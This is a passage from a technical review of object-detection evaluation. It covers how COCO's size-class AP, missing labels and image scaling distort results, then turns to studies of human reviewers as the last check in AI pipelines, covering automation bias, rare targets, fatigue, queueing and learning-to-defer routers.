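At one overlap threshold, overall AP is (1 + 1 + 3/5) / 3, or about 0.87, small-object AP is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83, and large-object AP is 1. Medium-object AP is undefined because the image has no medium objects. The false box of 5,000 pixels lowers overall AP but does not lower AP for any size category.

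An evaluation can also count an error in the wrong size class. If a detector draws a 45-by-45-pixel box around a 30-by-30-pixel car, the overlap is at most 900/2,025, or 0.44, which is too low for a match. The evaluation then records a missed small object and a medium-sized false alarm.

"Area" means different things for labeled objects and predicted boxes. COCO's labels include an outline of each object, called a mask, and the area inside the mask determines the object's size class, even when boxes are being evaluated. A predicted box has no mask, so its area is its width times its height, as in EasyCV's *coco tools*. If a hiker with spread arms has a box of 40 by 40 pixels but fills only 60% of it, the hiker's area is 960 pixels, which counts as small. A false alarm with the same size box around a rock would count as medium, because its area would be the full 1,600 pixels.

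Unlike COCO's program, MMDetection's *Source code for mmdet.core.evaluation.mean_ap* uses box area for real objects, not only for predicted ones, so it classes the hiker as medium. When evaluating predicted masks, COCO's program uses the area of the predicted box if the results file contains one. Detectron2, a toolkit from Facebook, first deletes the boxes from the file so that the mask's area is used instead.

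The published figure is an average over object categories, such as person or car, with each weighted equally. The program enters −1 for a category that has no objects of the given size (see the code quoted in the PyTorch forum thread *Precision and Recall missunderstanding*) and leaves those entries out of the average. Small-object and large-object AP can therefore cover different sets of categories. The program also keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image by default, so recall can't exceed two thirds in a frame that shows 150 people. This cap mostly affects small objects, because more of them fit in an image.

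AP by size can't replace a count of missed objects. Suppose one detector finds five of ten small objects and draws no false boxes. Another finds all ten, but its ranked list alternates between false and correct boxes, starting with a false one. Both have an AP of 0.5. With a perfect second check on every box, the first detector's pipeline would still miss half the objects, while the other's would find all of them. COCO's program also prints average recall by size, which is closer to what a pipeline designer needs. But that average includes strict overlap thresholds, so it counts some loosely boxed objects as missed.

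### Shrunken images and misplaced boxes

The size classes are based on pixels in the labelled image, which may not be the image the detector processes. For example, an object 40 pixels wide and 40 pixels tall is medium. If the first stage shrinks the frame's width and height fivefold, the object becomes 8 by 8 pixels, which is well within the small class, but the evaluation still counts it as medium.

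The stages of a pipeline may also process different versions of the image. In the driving method that uses its planner to choose regions, a car 96 pixels wide in the closer look is only 32 pixels wide in the first pass. A team that reports AP by size should state which version it measured the objects in and how large they were at each stage.

The same error in pixels also reduces a small box's overlap more than a large box's, as with the people in thermal drone images. If a square box of side *w* is off by *d* pixels sideways, its IoU with the correct box is (*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*). The table shows the IoU for an error of 4 pixels.

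| Side of box (pixels) | IoU | COCO thresholds passed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 6 |
| 96 | 0.92 | 9 |

If a detector found every object with exactly this error and drew no false boxes, its AP would be 30% for the 16-pixel objects and 90% for the 96-pixel ones.

Real detectors probably make smaller errors, in pixels, on smaller objects, so this example overstates the effect. Part of the gap in AP between small and large objects still comes from the measure itself. If a second check receives a crop with some margin around the box, the crop would still contain the whole object. For a pipeline, small-object recall measured at a loose overlap threshold, or by the distance between centres, is therefore more useful than AP.

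### Missing labels and rare categories

People who label images also miss small objects. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had COCO's 5,000 validation images relabelled. Annotators marked every possible object with a point, in three rounds so that later annotators could add what earlier ones had missed. Others drew a box around each point, and at least eleven people then judged what each box contained.

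The number of labelled objects rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Some of the increase comes from groups, such as crowds, that COCO had deliberately labelled as one object. A comparison of the two sets of labels showed that 16,219 objects had no box in the original. Only 2,685 of these were at least 40 pixels tall and had a class that annotators agreed on with a probability of 80% or more, so most of the missing objects were small, ambiguous or both. The new labels also miss some objects, but in an expert check of 600 images, the share they missed was about half that of the original labels.

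Missing labels can make a detector look better or worse. Suppose a set of images has 100 labelled small objects and 40 unlabelled ones, and a detector finds 60 of the labelled and 10 of the unlabelled. Its measured recall is 60%, but its true recall is 50%, because it found 70 of 140 objects. The evaluation also counts its 10 correct boxes around unlabelled objects as false alarms.

Both effects appear in Penquitt and colleagues' results. On COCO, the AP of a YOLOv8 detector fell from 51.7% with the original labels to 47.8% with the new ones, and that of an RT-DETR detector fell from 52.4% to 47.2%, so YOLOv8 overtook RT-DETR. On KITTI, a set of driving images, three detectors fine-tuned on the original labels fell from between 65% and 79% to about 27%. Grounding DINO, which detects whatever a text prompt describes, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. Penquitt and colleagues think this is probably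 because many of its apparent false alarms were real objects that the original labels had missed.

Missing labels are a particular problem when evaluating a second check. If the check confirms a hiker whom the annotators overlooked, the evaluation counts this as an error. Before counting the false alarms that a check lets through, a team should have someone inspect the confirmed boxes that match no label.

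Rare categories make AP by size less certain. *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (Onal and Chen, 2026) used 12,000 labelled insects for training and validation, of which 541 were bumblebees or moths. Those two categories make up less than 5% of the insects but have half the weight in the overall AP, which averages four categories. Dividing each category by size makes the groups smaller still, and a category with three small objects counts as much in small-object AP as one with 3,000. The 95% interval for a detector's recall is about 30% to 70% if it finds 10 of 20 small objects, but 45% to 55% if it finds 200 of 400.

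### Distance, volume and share of the image

An object's pixel area depends on its physical size, its distance from the camera, and how the camera and software scale the image. Other measures separate these factors.

| Size class based on | Changes if the image is shrunk | Changes if the image is cropped | Changes if the camera moves closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel area | yes | no | yes |
| Share of the image | no | yes | yes |
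| Distance | no | no | yes |
| Physical volume | no | no | no |

For driving, distance is often a better measure than width in pixels, because grouping recall by pixel width can combine objects that require very different braking. For a simple camera, an object's width in pixels is its real width times the focal length in pixels, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a truck 2.5 m wide at 80 m and a pedestrian 0.5 m wide at 16 m both span 31 pixels. A car travelling at 15 m/s must decelerate at 1.4 m/s² to stop before reaching the truck, but at 7 m/s² to stop before reaching the pedestrian.

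Physical volume is a suitable measure of object size for a robot that has to pick things up. DeTone, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boxer*, use it to evaluate a system that turns two-dimensional boxes in indoor video into three-dimensional ones. They count objects under 0.01 m³ (a cube with sides of about 21.5 cm) as small and those over 0.1 m³ (a cube with sides of about 46 cm) as large. Their test recordings contained 2,908 small objects, 1,848 medium and 1,839 large. Small objects accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between their network and an earlier one, CuTR. Studies of cancer screening likewise use physical size, giving tumour sizes in millimetres rather than pixels.

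*Boxer* is also a two-stage design, because the network can only process objects that an ordinary detector has boxed. On recordings with depth data, it reached an AP of 0.204 with a detector's boxes and 0.412 with boxes from the labels. The labelled boxes missed no objects, but they were also better placed and free of false alarms, so missed objects explain only part of the difference.

An object's share of the image stays the same when the image is resized, but its COCO size class can change because COCO defines the classes by area in pixels. An object at the upper limit of the small class covers 0.25% of a 640 by 640 pixel image but 0.05% of a 1,920 by 1,080 video frame. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (Wang, 2026) reports the median share of the image covered by a bounding box for each of six grape diseases. The smallest median, for black rot, is 0.57% of a 640 by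 640 image, or about 48 by 48 pixels, which COCO counts as medium.

Box size can also reflect how annotators drew the boxes. In the grape data, the median box for mosaic virus covers 43% of the image because annotators mostly marked whole leaves. For the other diseases, they marked individual patches of damage. Mosaic virus had the fewest test examples (63) and the highest AP (0.76). When Wang cut the mosaic virus boxes to the central quarter of their area and retrained the detector, AP for mosaic virus fell to 0.46. The AP of the other five diseases changed by no more than it varies between training runs.

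Smaller boxes are harder to match, which may explain part of that fall. But Wang also ran the original detector on 5,156 pictures of cassava, maize and tomato plants, none of which can have a grape disease. It drew 12,221 boxes and labelled 65.7% of them mosaic virus. Retraining with the smaller boxes cut the mosaic virus false alarms by 66%. The category with the largest boxes and the best AP was therefore the least reliable on unfamiliar plants, and AP by size on the grape images did not show this.

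### Out-of-the-box detectors on aerial views

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on military footage. Only members of their project have the footage, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. The test used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles. The researchers ran each detector as published and again after further training on VisDrone, a public set of drone images from Chinese cities. The table gives the AP of three of the detectors in percent, averaged over the ten overlap thresholds.

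| Detector | Training | All | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | As published | 15.9 | 7.7 | 25.0 | 54.9 |
| RT-DETR | With VisDrone | 13.5 | 8.1 | 19.8 | 39.7 |
| YOLO-World | As published | 15.8 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 55.2 |
| YOLO-World | With VisDrone | 11.4 | 6.7 | 19.9 | 33.0 |
| YOLO11 | As published | 14.8 | 7.4 | 24.2 | 53.4 |
| YOLO11 | With VisDrone | 9.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 16.1 |

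No detector reached an AP of 10% on small objects in the aerial frames alone. In this test, total AP tracked AP on small objects more closely than AP on large ones. YOLOv5 had the highest AP on large objects, 58.9%, but the lowest on small ones, 3.2%, and its total of 13.1% was the lowest of any detector as published.

Training on drone images improved detection in aerial frames but did not reliably improve detection of small objects. At an overlap of 0.5, the score of one version of RT-DETR rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial frames and fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on frames filmed from the ground. Small-object AP changed by at most 1.7 points for any detector and sometimes fell, while large-object AP always fell steeply. A first stage for a drone would probably need training images from its own setting.

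All the aerial frames come from one site in France and all the ground frames from one in Norway, some of them in snow, so differences between the viewpoints may also be due to location. Some of the low scores also have little to do with whether the detector found the target. The labelled box around a tank includes the gun barrel, and detectors occasionally left the barrel out of their boxes, which lowered the overlap. Liezenga and colleagues question whether that matters to someone who only needs to know that the tank is there.

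An AP below 10% could mean that the detectors drew no boxes for most of the small targets, or that they drew boxes that were loose or had low scores. A second check could still use those loose or low-scoring boxes. Measuring recall with all the low-scoring boxes kept would distinguish the two cases.

### Pollinators: slicing and routing by size

Onal and Chen tried to improve small-object detection directly, in a competition to find bees, bumblebees, hoverflies and moths in video of fields. The test set had 4,763 frames from 53 videos. The organizers withheld its labels and allowed each team ten submissions.

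One method, slicing, cuts each frame into overlapping tiles of about 700 pixels so that the insects fill more of the detector's input. A detector trained only on whole frames gave many false alarms on tiles, so Onal and Chen trained a second copy on tiles and merged its boxes, except those for hoverflies, with the whole-frame detector's.

Another method chose between detectors by box size, to use each for the sizes it handled best. It took boxes under 32² pixels from the merged YOLO detectors, boxes between 32² and 96² from RF-DETR (a relative of RT-DETR), and larger boxes from the whole-frame YOLO detector. All the detectors ran on every frame, so the method saved no computation. The table gives AP at an overlap of 0.5, except in the last column, which gives the competition's main measure.

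| System | Small | Medium | Large | All | All, ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26m, whole frame | 0.367 | 0.438 | 0.811 | 0.546 | 0.366 |
| YOLO26m, whole frame and slices | 0.405 | 0.451 | 0.795 | 0.549 | 0.368 |
| RF-DETR at 1,120 pixels | 0.383 | 0.526 | 0.720 | 0.577 | 0.379 |
| Detectors chosen by size | 0.389 | 0.516 | 0.812 | 0.558 | 0.369 |
| RF-DETR at 1,344 pixels | 0.410 | 0.500 | 0.720 | 0.598 | 0.405 |

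Slicing raised small-object AP by 0.038 but overall AP by only 0.003. Choosing by size gave a lower overall AP than RF-DETR at 1,120 pixels, even though it was better on small objects, much better on large ones and only slightly worse on medium ones.

This is possible because the total is computed from one ranked list of boxes of all sizes, and the two kinds of detector may use different ranges of scores. Suppose one detector gives a correct small box 0.9 and a false small box 0.8, while another gives a correct large box 0.5 and a false large box 0.3. In each size class, the correct box ranks first and AP is 1. In the joint list, the false small box ranks above the correct large box, and AP falls to (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. Recalibrating each detector's scores before merging might recover some of this loss, but Onal and Chen did not test that.

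A rule based on predicted size can also lose objects that every detector found. Suppose the sliced detector draws a box of 33 by 33 pixels around a bee, and RF-DETR draws one of 31 by 31 around the same bee. The rule discards both, because it accepts only boxes under 32² pixels from the sliced detector and only larger ones from RF-DETR. A pipeline that routes by size should let the ranges overlap and remove duplicates afterwards.

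The best result came from a single detector, RF-DETR, at higher resolution. Going from 1,120 to 1,344 pixels raised its small-object AP by 0.027 and its total at the main measure by 0.026. AP rose for all four insects, but medium-object AP fell by 0.026. Onal and Chen trained each system only once, so differences of this size may partly be chance. Continuing from the 1,344-pixel model at 1,536 pixels lowered the total to 0.395. On images the model had already seen in training, the same step raised the total from 0.886 to 0.921, so a team that relied on those images would have picked the worse system.

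Some of the remaining errors had little to do with size. Hoverflies had the lowest AP in every system, between 0.133 and 0.154, although the training images contained seven times as many hoverflies as bumblebees. In examples that Onal and Chen examined, the detector often placed its box accurately but labeled the hoverfly a bee. Training on 3,506 enlarged crops of hoverflies did not help. A second check for this error needs to be better at telling hoverflies from bees, and enlarging the picture may not be enough.

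### Grape diseases: higher resolution, same total

Wang's study of grape diseases gives better evidence about resolution because Wang repeated each training run. The study used 3,288 images with 11,995 boxes. Wang trained YOLO11n five times with 640-pixel inputs and five times with 960-pixel inputs, changing only the random starting point between runs at the same resolution. The table gives mean AP in percent over ten overlap thresholds.

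| Objects | 640 pixels | 960 pixels | Difference (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.6 | 18.0 | +1.35 | 0.018 |
| Medium | 36.6 | 41.8 | +5.22 | 0.075 |
| Large | 58.7 | 58.1 | −0.56 | 0.37 |
| All | 50.8 | 50.6 | −0.21 | 0.73 |

Small-object AP rose, but total AP did not. Wang had chosen small-object AP as the main outcome before the experiment, which makes its *p* value more credible than if it were the lowest of several. The published means and spreads give 95% intervals of about 0.3 to 2.4 points for the gain in small-object AP and about −1.6 to +1.2 points for the change in total AP. Any change in the total was therefore small, but the experiment did not show that there was none. At an overlap of 0.5, the total rose by 1.2 points (*p* = 0.055), which suggests that the larger input may have helped the detector find damage but not place its boxes more tightly.

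The platform that published the images had already stretched them to 640 by 640 pixels, so the 960-pixel runs only enlarged them. This fits the earlier result that enlargement adds no information but can make the remaining detail easier to use. Using the original photographs might help more.

The repeated runs also show that a single run proves little. Wang compared five detectors and input sizes, trained once each, and their total AP at an overlap of 0.5 differed by at most 1.54 points, which is about the spread expected among five runs of the same detector. Medium-object AP at 640 pixels looked very stable over the first three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but two more runs raised the standard deviation to 2.45 points.

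### A pipeline counted by size

AP by size scores a ranked list of detections, so it doesn't show how many objects a staged pipeline accepts, sends to a stronger check or misses. The example below uses invented numbers to follow 1,000 real objects through a pipeline. It leaves out false boxes.

| | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 400 | 350 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Accepted from the first stage | 160 | 280 | 235 | 675 |
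| Routed to the second check | 80 | 50 | 12 | 142 |
| Missed by the first stage | 160 | 20 | 3 | 183 |
| Recovered by the second check | 40 | 45 | 11 | 96 |
| Recall without the check | 40.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 67.5% |
| Recall with the check | 50.0% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 77.1% |
| Recall with a perfect check | 60.0% | 94.3% | 98.8% | 81.7% |

The second check raises total recall from 67.5% to 77.1%. Small-object recall rises by ten points, but only to 50%. The pipeline still misses 229 objects, and 200 of them are small. The second check failed to recognize 40 of those 200, and the other 160 never reached it.

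A perfect second check would raise small-object recall to only 60%, the limit of 1 − *m* derived earlier. A better first stage could also reach 60% with the existing check. If it drew low-scoring boxes around half of the 160 missed small objects, the pipeline would route 80 more objects to the check, which would recover 40 of them at its present rate. For medium objects, a perfect check would add only 1.4 points, so better results on them would not justify choosing a more expensive check.

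Total recall also depends on how many objects of each size the test contains. Suppose the team flies the drone higher, and 700 of the next 1,000 objects are small, 200 medium and 100 large. If the pipeline performs as before within each size class, total recall falls from 77.1% to about 63%. A team could also raise total recall by testing on closer views, even if the pipeline had not improved.

The table leaves out false boxes, which determine the check's workload. If the 80 small objects are mixed with 720 false boxes of similar size, the check has to examine 800 boxes to recover 40 objects. If it wrongly confirms 5% of the false boxes, it also adds 36 false alarms to those 40 objects.

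### What to report for each size class

A team that publishes results for a staged pipeline can make it possible to check this kind of reasoning by giving the following for each size class:

- **Counts.** The number of real objects, how the team measured their size, and in which version of the image. If the results cover several categories, the counts should show which ones have only a few objects of a given size.
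- **Routing rate.** The share of real objects that the pipeline routes, and separately the share of all boxes. In the illustration, the pipeline routes 20% of the small objects, but with the 720 false boxes, nine in ten of the small boxes sent to the check contain nothing.
- **Recovery.** The share of routed objects that the second check recovers, and how many objects it loses by rejecting boxes that were right.
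- **Remaining misses.** Objects that the first stage never boxed, separately from those that the second check received and rejected. Finding the unboxed ones requires people to label whole frames at full resolution, preferably in more than one round, since annotators overlook small objects too.
- **False alarms.** The number per image before and after the check, grouped by the size of the box, because a false alarm has no real object to measure. The test should include frames that contain nothing.
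- **Intervals.** In the illustration, the check recovers 11 of 12 large objects, or 92%, but the 95% interval is 65% to 99%.

Simple intervals like this one assume that the objects are independent, but objects in the same video are not. Suppose the 400 small objects include 20 from each of 20 flights, and outcomes within a flight have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, leaving the equivalent of about 83 independent objects. The interval for a recall of 50% then widens from 45–55% to about 40–60%. To get such an interval without estimating the correlation, a team can repeatedly draw whole flights at random from its data, with replacement, and recalculate recall each time.

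## How well people perform as the last check

In many pipelines, the last check is a human reviewer. Designers often estimate the reviewer's accuracy from records of people who did the same task alone on an ordinary mix of cases, but accuracy in the pipeline can be far lower. The cases routed to the reviewer are harder than average, and they contain a different share of real targets, which affects how readily people report one. The reviewer may also know that a machine has already checked the case and what result it gave.

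In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of deciding whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. On the images used to tune the pipeline, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The routing rule sent people the images that scored between two thresholds, about 1% of the total. The model was right on 97.8% of the test images it kept and 57.7% of those it sent to people.

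The researchers then asked 198 people, recruited online, to judge 80 of the routed images. With no information about the model, they were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A designer who assumed 96.1% accuracy would expect review of 1,000 routed images to raise the number of correct answers from 577 to 961. At 58.4% accuracy, it would rise only to 584.

The two human figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different people and the researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was wrong on half of them. But the participants also did worse on the images that the model got wrong, which are the ones a second check is for. They classified only about half of these correctly, compared with about 66% of the images that the model got right.

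### What reviewers are told

Bondi and colleagues also varied the message beside each image. Participants saw the model's prediction, a notice that the model had deferred, both, or neither. Each participant judged 20 images under each condition.

| Message beside the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Prediction only | about 56.5% |
| Deferral only | 61.9% |
| Both | about 59% |

The two approximate values follow from averages in the paper. Overall, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, and showing the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Neither effect is likely to be due to chance. Bondi and colleagues think participants took the deferral message as a sign that an image was hard and concentrated more, but they did not record how long participants looked at the images.

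The harm from showing predictions is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Seeing the prediction made participants agree with the model 8 percentage points more often overall, 11.6 points when they were unsure of their own answer and 4.5 when they were confident. On images that the model had misclassified, the prediction alone cut their accuracy by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. On images it had classified correctly, the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points. This gain was smaller because participants already agreed with most of the correct predictions.

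If these two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction alone would help whenever the model was right on more than 63% of the routed images (8.7 / (8.7 + 5.1)). Here it was right on 57.7%, so showing the prediction would do slight harm. A pipeline whose routed outputs are more often correct might benefit from showing it.

This account does not explain why participants' overall accuracy was about three points lower with both messages than with the deferral message alone. On the misclassified images, they performed at about chance in both cases.

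Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern with other data, other tasks or more expert reviewers. Two specialists who took the same survey did better when they knew about the deferral, but the other effects differed.

Clinicians also made less accurate diagnoses when they received wrong advice in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Bondi and colleagues describe. People don't always follow a machine, though. In another study that Bondi and colleagues cite, staff at a child-welfare hotline changed their decisions in response to a risk score but recognised many of its mistakes.

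Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, warn of automation bias in breast imaging. In one of their examples, a radiologist signs off a mammogram quickly because the software marked nothing, and overlooks a small tumour. Their examples are invented, so they do not show how often this happens. A reviewer can limit the software's influence by forming her own view first, as radiologists did in the MASAI screening trial by reading each examination without the software's marks and then with them.

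There is less evidence that it helps to tell reviewers when a case has been deferred to them. The 2026 routing methods described below model a reviewer's accuracy, but none of them tests what information to show the reviewer.

### When targets are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the evidence. In a baggage-screening experiment, people found a smaller share of targets and raised fewer false alarms when 1% of bags contained a target than when 50% did. One explanation is that people adjust to what they have recently seen, so after a long run of images without targets, they require stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner.

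The evidence from radiology is mixed. Experiments found the effect for lung nodules on chest X-rays and for blood clots in the lungs, but a study of chest X-rays in which the share of abnormal cases ranged from 2% to 28% did not find it.

Routing changes how often a reviewer encounters a target. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain one, and the pipeline routes 1,000 images to the reviewer, including 80 of the 100. Targets then appear in 8% of the images she sees instead of 1%, which should make her less likely to overlook one. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, expect opposing effects if software removes the easy normal scans. The remaining cases would be harder and perhaps more tiring, but a larger share of them would be abnormal, which should help radiologists find a larger share of the abnormalities.

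People who check an audit sample, by contrast, see few targets. In the same illustration, the 9,000 accepted images contain 20 targets, or about 0.2%. If an auditor finds only 60% of the targets in her sample, she will estimate that about 12 targets got through instead of 20.

In the baggage experiments, short periods with many targets removed the effect. A team could similarly mix images with known targets into the audit. It could also use the share of these targets that the auditor finds to correct her estimate.

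### Tracing a figure about fatigue

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, report that radiologists' recall, the share of cancers they flagged, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings. Doctors call this measure sensitivity. In screening, "recall" also means calling a woman back for more tests, so "recall rate" can refer to either.

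Their source is Cowley and Gale (1997), *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*. It used data from a British self-assessment scheme in which radiologists read a set of test films. According to the abstract, time of day had no significant effect, but performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes of reading. The abstract does not mention 78% or 66%.

Two later papers that Gale co-wrote describe the result more cautiously. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' 2014 review reports that readers of the 120-case test set, about a third of it malignant, showed a "trend" towards missing more cancers and raising fewer false alarms. *The time course of cancer detection performance*, by Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, describes the result as consistent with a rising threshold, with readers demanding more evidence before flagging a case.

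The figure therefore comes from a test with an unusually high share of cancers, and it may reflect readers' growing reluctance to flag cases more than declining skill. For example, if a third of the cases are malignant, total accuracy stays at 79.3% when sensitivity falls from 78% to 66% and specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly clear, rises from 80% to 86%.

### Fatigue within a session and over a shift

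The 2014 paper also re-analysed six earlier studies, combining two of them, to see how performance changed during a reading session. The table gives the estimated change from the start to the end of a session, in percentage points.

| Images | Readers | Cases per session | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 18 | 100 | −8 (*p* = 0.021) | +5 (not significant) |
| Chest CT scans | 44 | 100 | −41 (*p* < 0.001) | +3 (not significant) |
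| Bone X-rays | 40 | 60 | −1 (not significant) | +27 (*p* = 0.009) |
| Mammograms | 8 | about 50 | −7 (not significant) | +7 (not significant) |
| Mammograms | 8 | 27 | +15 (*p* < 0.001) | +8 (*p* = 0.015) |

Readers became less willing to call a case abnormal in the three longest sessions, but improved on both measures in the shortest. In every study that recorded times, readers spent 9% to 23% less time per case by the end.

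Most of these studies used only a few case orders, so part of the 41-point fall may come from harder scans appearing late. Between 41% and 76% of the cases were abnormal, far more than in screening.

A randomized trial in the English breast screening programme, described by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, gives better evidence about routine work. It covered more than a million women, and two readers examined each batch of about 35 mammograms. In one group, both readers went through the batch in the same order, while in the other, one reader went through it backwards. If attention faded during a batch, two readers using the same order would both be least alert for the same women, so that group would find fewer cancers.

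Imaging Technology News (2016) reports nearly equal detection rates for the two groups, 0.87% with the same order and 0.88% with opposite orders. Readers called back fewer women as a batch went on but found cancers at a constant rate, so they seem to have become more precise. The trial is strong evidence against a loss of attention over 35 cases, but it does not show what happens over 100 cases or more than an hour of reading.

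Readers may also need a few cases to settle in. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and their co-authors studied records of more than 170,000 screening cases read by seven people. The call-back rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for the first ten cases after a break than for the next ten.

The evidence for harm from long working days is stronger, though not uniform. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review four reader experiments:

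- **Bone fractures.** The area under the ROC curve for 40 readers fell from 0.885 before a day's work to 0.852 after it.
- **Lung nodules.** Radiologists in training scored 79% before work and 75% after. Fully trained radiologists showed no such fall.
- **Major fractures in patients with multiple injuries.** Twenty radiologists who had worked eight hours did as well as 20 rested ones.
- **Overnight shifts.** The accuracy of 12 radiologists fell from 0.926 on a normal day to 0.806 after a night shift.

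In hospital records of 8,062 scans that trainees read on long shifts, the rate of major disagreements with the final report rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours of the shift. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major discrepancies. These results support shortening shifts more than they support stopping a reviewer after a fixed number of cases.

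Tiredness can also produce false alarms. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) reports that less experienced radiologists called back more women later in the day, while those with more than five years' experience did not.

### Queues and staffing

A routing rule can also send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Suppose a pipeline produces 6,000 outputs an hour and sends 5% of them, or 300, to reviewers. A careful review takes 30 seconds, so two reviewers can complete 240 an hour. If they keep to 30 seconds, the queue grows by 60 cases an hour, and after four hours a new case waits an hour. To prevent a queue, they would have to spend only 24 seconds on each case.

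Sending reviewers fewer cases can remove more errors, because they have more time for each one. Suppose 120 of 300 routed outputs are wrong, and two reviewers correct 75% of the errors they receive when they spend 30 seconds on each case, but 65% when they spend 24 seconds. If they have only 24 seconds for each of the 300 cases, they correct 78 errors. A stricter rule that drops 60 outputs, 12 of them wrong, gives them 30 seconds for each remaining case, and they correct 81. With a third reviewer, the team could keep all 300 cases, spend 30 seconds on each, and correct 90. The best threshold therefore depends on how many reviewers are working, and one that suits three reviewers during the day may overload a single reviewer at night.

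Matching the average load to the average capacity isn't enough, because cases arrive unevenly. In a standard model from queueing theory, cases arrive at random for one reviewer, and review times vary widely around their mean. If she is busy for a share *u* of her time, the average wait is

wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × mean review time

If a reviewer takes an average of 30 seconds per case, cases wait an average of 2 minutes when she is busy 80% of the time, 4.5 minutes at 90% and 9.5 minutes at 95%. A search team that needs quick answers has to leave its reviewer some idle time.

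Estimates of the work that routing saves also depend on the time per case. Bondi and colleagues calculate that their rule leaves people about 1,000 images a month to review instead of 109,000, which takes three hours instead of 302. The 302-hour figure is based on ten seconds for every image. If easy images take one second, as they assume elsewhere, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, and routing would reduce the time about tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

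Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, derive thresholds from a fixed review budget. They assume that scores are calibrated and reviewers never err. Under these assumptions, if an output has probability *p* of belonging to the positive class, the expected gain from reviewing it is min(*p*, 1 − *p*), so a team maximizes accuracy by spending its budget on a band of scores centred on 0.5. They tested the framework on simulated scores, with no human reviewers.

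Fallible reviewers make the useful band narrower. If a reviewer is right with probability *q* on every case, the gain from a review is

min(*p*, 1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)

Reviews help for scores between 0.05 and 0.95 when *q* is 0.95, but only between about 0.38 and 0.62 when *q* is 0.619, the best result in Bondi and colleagues' experiment. Outside that range, extra reviewers would lower the pipeline's accuracy.

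### Routing rules that model the reviewer

If reviewers tire, sending them a case also makes mistakes on later cases more likely, which the optimal two-stage rule ignores. For example, if each review lowers a person's accuracy on each of her next 40 cases by 0.1 percentage points, it adds 0.04 expected errors. A case is then worth sending only if reviewing it is expected to prevent more than 0.04 errors.

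Zhang and colleagues build this effect into learning to defer. Their router uses both the image and the number of cases the reviewer has already handled. It learns by trial and error over whole sessions, within upper and lower limits on her workload. Her accuracy rises as she warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. On one of their example curves, in a session of 100 cases, she would be right about 96% of the time after 20 reviews and 73% after 60.

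On four image collections, the method's accuracy, averaged over all routing rates, was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best of four rivals. All the reviewers were simulated, and they tired equally from easy and hard cases and did not recover during a session. When a simulated reviewer hardly tired, dividing the work between the reviewer and the model gave no advantage over using only one of them. Zhang and colleagues applied the curve that falls from 78% to 66% to a simulated reviewer of colon tissue images, though they present it as a test against real behaviour.

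Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use a router that learns how a reviewer's accuracy changed over past sessions, rather than assuming a particular fatigue curve. The router also uses the result of her most recent verified answer. They took accuracy curves from three real annotators of CIFAR-10H, the set of small labelled images used in earlier deferral experiments. Nine of the set's annotators passed its attention checks but became more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions.

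With simulated reviewers who followed the three curves, the method raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points over a router that ignored time. When Mou and colleagues then replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the smallest could be chance. The annotators had labelled the images without help from a model, so the replay doesn't show how they would have reacted to routed cases or to a model's prediction.

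Most of the gain came from learning how the reviewer's accuracy changes over time. In the simulations, withholding all feedback about her answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when her accuracy fell in a way not seen in the training sessions. For chest X-rays, the researchers simulated the radiologist and deliberately exaggerated her decline, so the size of that gain is weak evidence of what would happen in a real hospital.

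A router that has stopped sending cases to a tired reviewer can detect her recovery only by occasionally sending her a case as a test, as the online method of Dang and colleagues does. Mou and colleagues warn that when the router rates a reviewer as unreliable, the model takes over more decisions, which leaves fewer people to catch the model's own mistakes.

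## Evidence from breast cancer screening

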